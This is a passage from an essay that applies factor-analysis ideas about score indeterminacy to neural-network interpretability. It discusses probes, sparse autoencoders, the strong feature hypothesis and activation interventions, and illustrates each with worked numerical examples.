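He argues that stacking layers makes the latents in higher layers more indeterminate. A layer's unique variances and rotation are usually identified only if it has far fewer latents than the layer below, so each layer up has fewer indicators. For example, suppose the 4,000 outputs fall into four groups of 1,000, each group loads .1 on its own latent, and those four latents load .1 on a single top latent. The top latent's posterior variance is then about .965, compared with .024 if all the outputs loaded .1 on it directly.

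Peeters says that, apart from degenerate cases, a tall enough stack is bound to reach a collapsed layer. But a stack of any given height need not contain one. Strong connections can compensate for having few indicators, since three indicators with loadings of .9 give a top latent a ρ² of .93. Designers can also connect higher latents directly to the data. Peeters proposes a single generative layer with many outputs, followed by layers that a network computes upwards from it. Each upper layer, like a component, is a function of what lies below it, so it adds no indeterminacy of its own.

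### A probe is a component

A probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is cheerful. The activations determine its value exactly, so it has no posterior distribution and no score indeterminacy. In factor analysis terms, a probe is a component, as is any fixed direction in the activations.

The claim that the probe measures cheerfulness goes further. Suppose its values correlate .8 both with people's ratings of cheerfulness and with the shortness of the sentence. The formula for the minimum correlation holds for any two variables that correlate equally with a third, so cheerfulness and shortness could correlate as little as 2 × .8² − 1 = .28. The probe's values alone don't show which of them it measures.

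The weights may also be arbitrary. With 768 activations and 500 labelled sentences, infinitely many probes can usually reproduce every label perfectly. Each gives exact values for a new sentence, but these values can differ between probes. Labelling more sentences reduces this problem, whereas testing more people does not reduce the indeterminacy of factor scores.

### More latents than activations

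Sparse autoencoders have Wilson's shortage of equations on a larger scale. The GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues have 16,384 latents for 768 activations, so the latent values have at least 15,616 degrees of freedom even if the features are known and reconstruct the activations exactly. The comparison with Wilson is based only on the algebra and does not come from the papers on sparse autoencoders.

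A small example shows how sparsity can close the gap. Suppose two activations represent three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (.6, .8), and the latents cannot be negative.

| Activations | Latents that rebuild them | Active latents | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |
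| (3, 1) | 2.25, 0, 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 |

For the activations (3, 4), the third solution has both the fewest active latents and the lowest total. For (3, 1), two solutions tie on the number of active latents, but one has a lower total. The answer can therefore depend on which kind of sparsity the researcher chooses.

A trained encoder returns one set of latents for each input, which hides this choice. Those values are exact in the same sense as a probe's. But if they are meant to recover how much of each feature the network put into its activations, they are estimates, and their accuracy depends on whether the network's features are sparse. Ordinary factor analysis can't rely on sparsity in this way, because the undetermined part of a normally distributed factor can be any suitable random numbers.

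### Whether the features are real

Work on sparse autoencoders started from the ideas that networks represent at least some concepts as directions and that a layer can hold more of these directions than it has activations, which is called superposition. The strong feature hypothesis is the much larger claim that everything a network represents is a direction with a meaning people can understand, so a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. This is a realist reading in the sense that psychologists apply to g.

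In 2024, some interpretability researchers objected to the hypothesis. One objection was that there is no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be a single feature or a combination of breeds, and an autoencoder with enough latents could give every piece of text its own latent. Another was that some internal variables may have no meaning outside the calculation. For example, a program may use a counter to track how many times a step has run, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input.

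The most fundamental objection was that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions, and no single number inside the program has to represent that reason. In that case, a complete list of directions would not show how the program decides, although it could still include many real features.

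Later experiments mostly support the narrower claim. The results of Leask and colleagues count against a unique and complete list, and their advice to fit a dictionary's size to the task is what an instrumentalist would recommend. Song and colleagues found consistency between runs, which is more hopeful, but runs of the same method can also agree because they share a bias, such as the preference for "blue square".

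Kent Johnson's classification of claims about factors is useful here, although he wrote about mental tests. A claim that a layer contains information about colour can still hold after a change of dictionary, but a claim that one particular latent is the network's colour feature often will not. Claims about subspaces fall between these two, such as claims about the region that the unstable features found by Gerasimov and colleagues seemed to share from run to run. It is reasonable to think a subspace is real and still treat the axes within it as a choice.

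### What changing the activations adds

Psychologists can't set a person's g to a chosen value. They can offer lessons or better nutrition and hope that these affect g and nothing else. A researcher can change a network's activations and leave the rest of the calculation as it was, so any change in the output must come from the changed activations.

It also removes the obstacle in Borsboom and colleagues' example of John, whose memory an experimenter would have to erase between attempts at the same question. A language model with fixed weights can process the same sentence any number of times without remembering it. The researcher can therefore measure an effect within one network on one input, instead of inferring it from differences among people.

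An effect doesn't show that the chosen direction is one of the network's own units, however. Suppose an output equals twice the first activation plus the second. Moving the activations by a distance of 1 has these effects:

| Direction of the change | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (.71, .71) | 2.12 |
| (.89, .45) | 2.24 |
| (−.45, .89) | 0 |

Almost every direction has some effect. The largest comes from moving along (.89, .45), which is parallel to the weights (2, 1). In a space of three or more dimensions, as in any real layer, many directions have 80% of the largest possible effect. Two research teams could each find one of these and call it the feature that controls the output, even though the cosine between their directions could be as low as .28, by the same arithmetic as for factor scores.

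Measuring more outputs helps show which parts of the space matter. But if the effects are linear, it still doesn't fix the axes, because rotating the activations and the next layer's weights together doesn't change any prediction.

Nonlinear effects can distinguish between candidate sets of axes. For example, if an output is max(a, 0) + max(b, 0), where a and b are two activations, raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 whatever the value of b. If the axes are rotated by 45°, moving along one of the new axes raises a and b together. Raising both by 1 increases the output by 2 from (0, 0) but by only 1 from (2, −2), so the effect of moving along one new axis depends on the position along the other. Testing for this dependence requires changing two directions at once, by amounts small enough to keep the activations within the range that real inputs produce. The test can identify the axes on which the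 next step of the calculation works.
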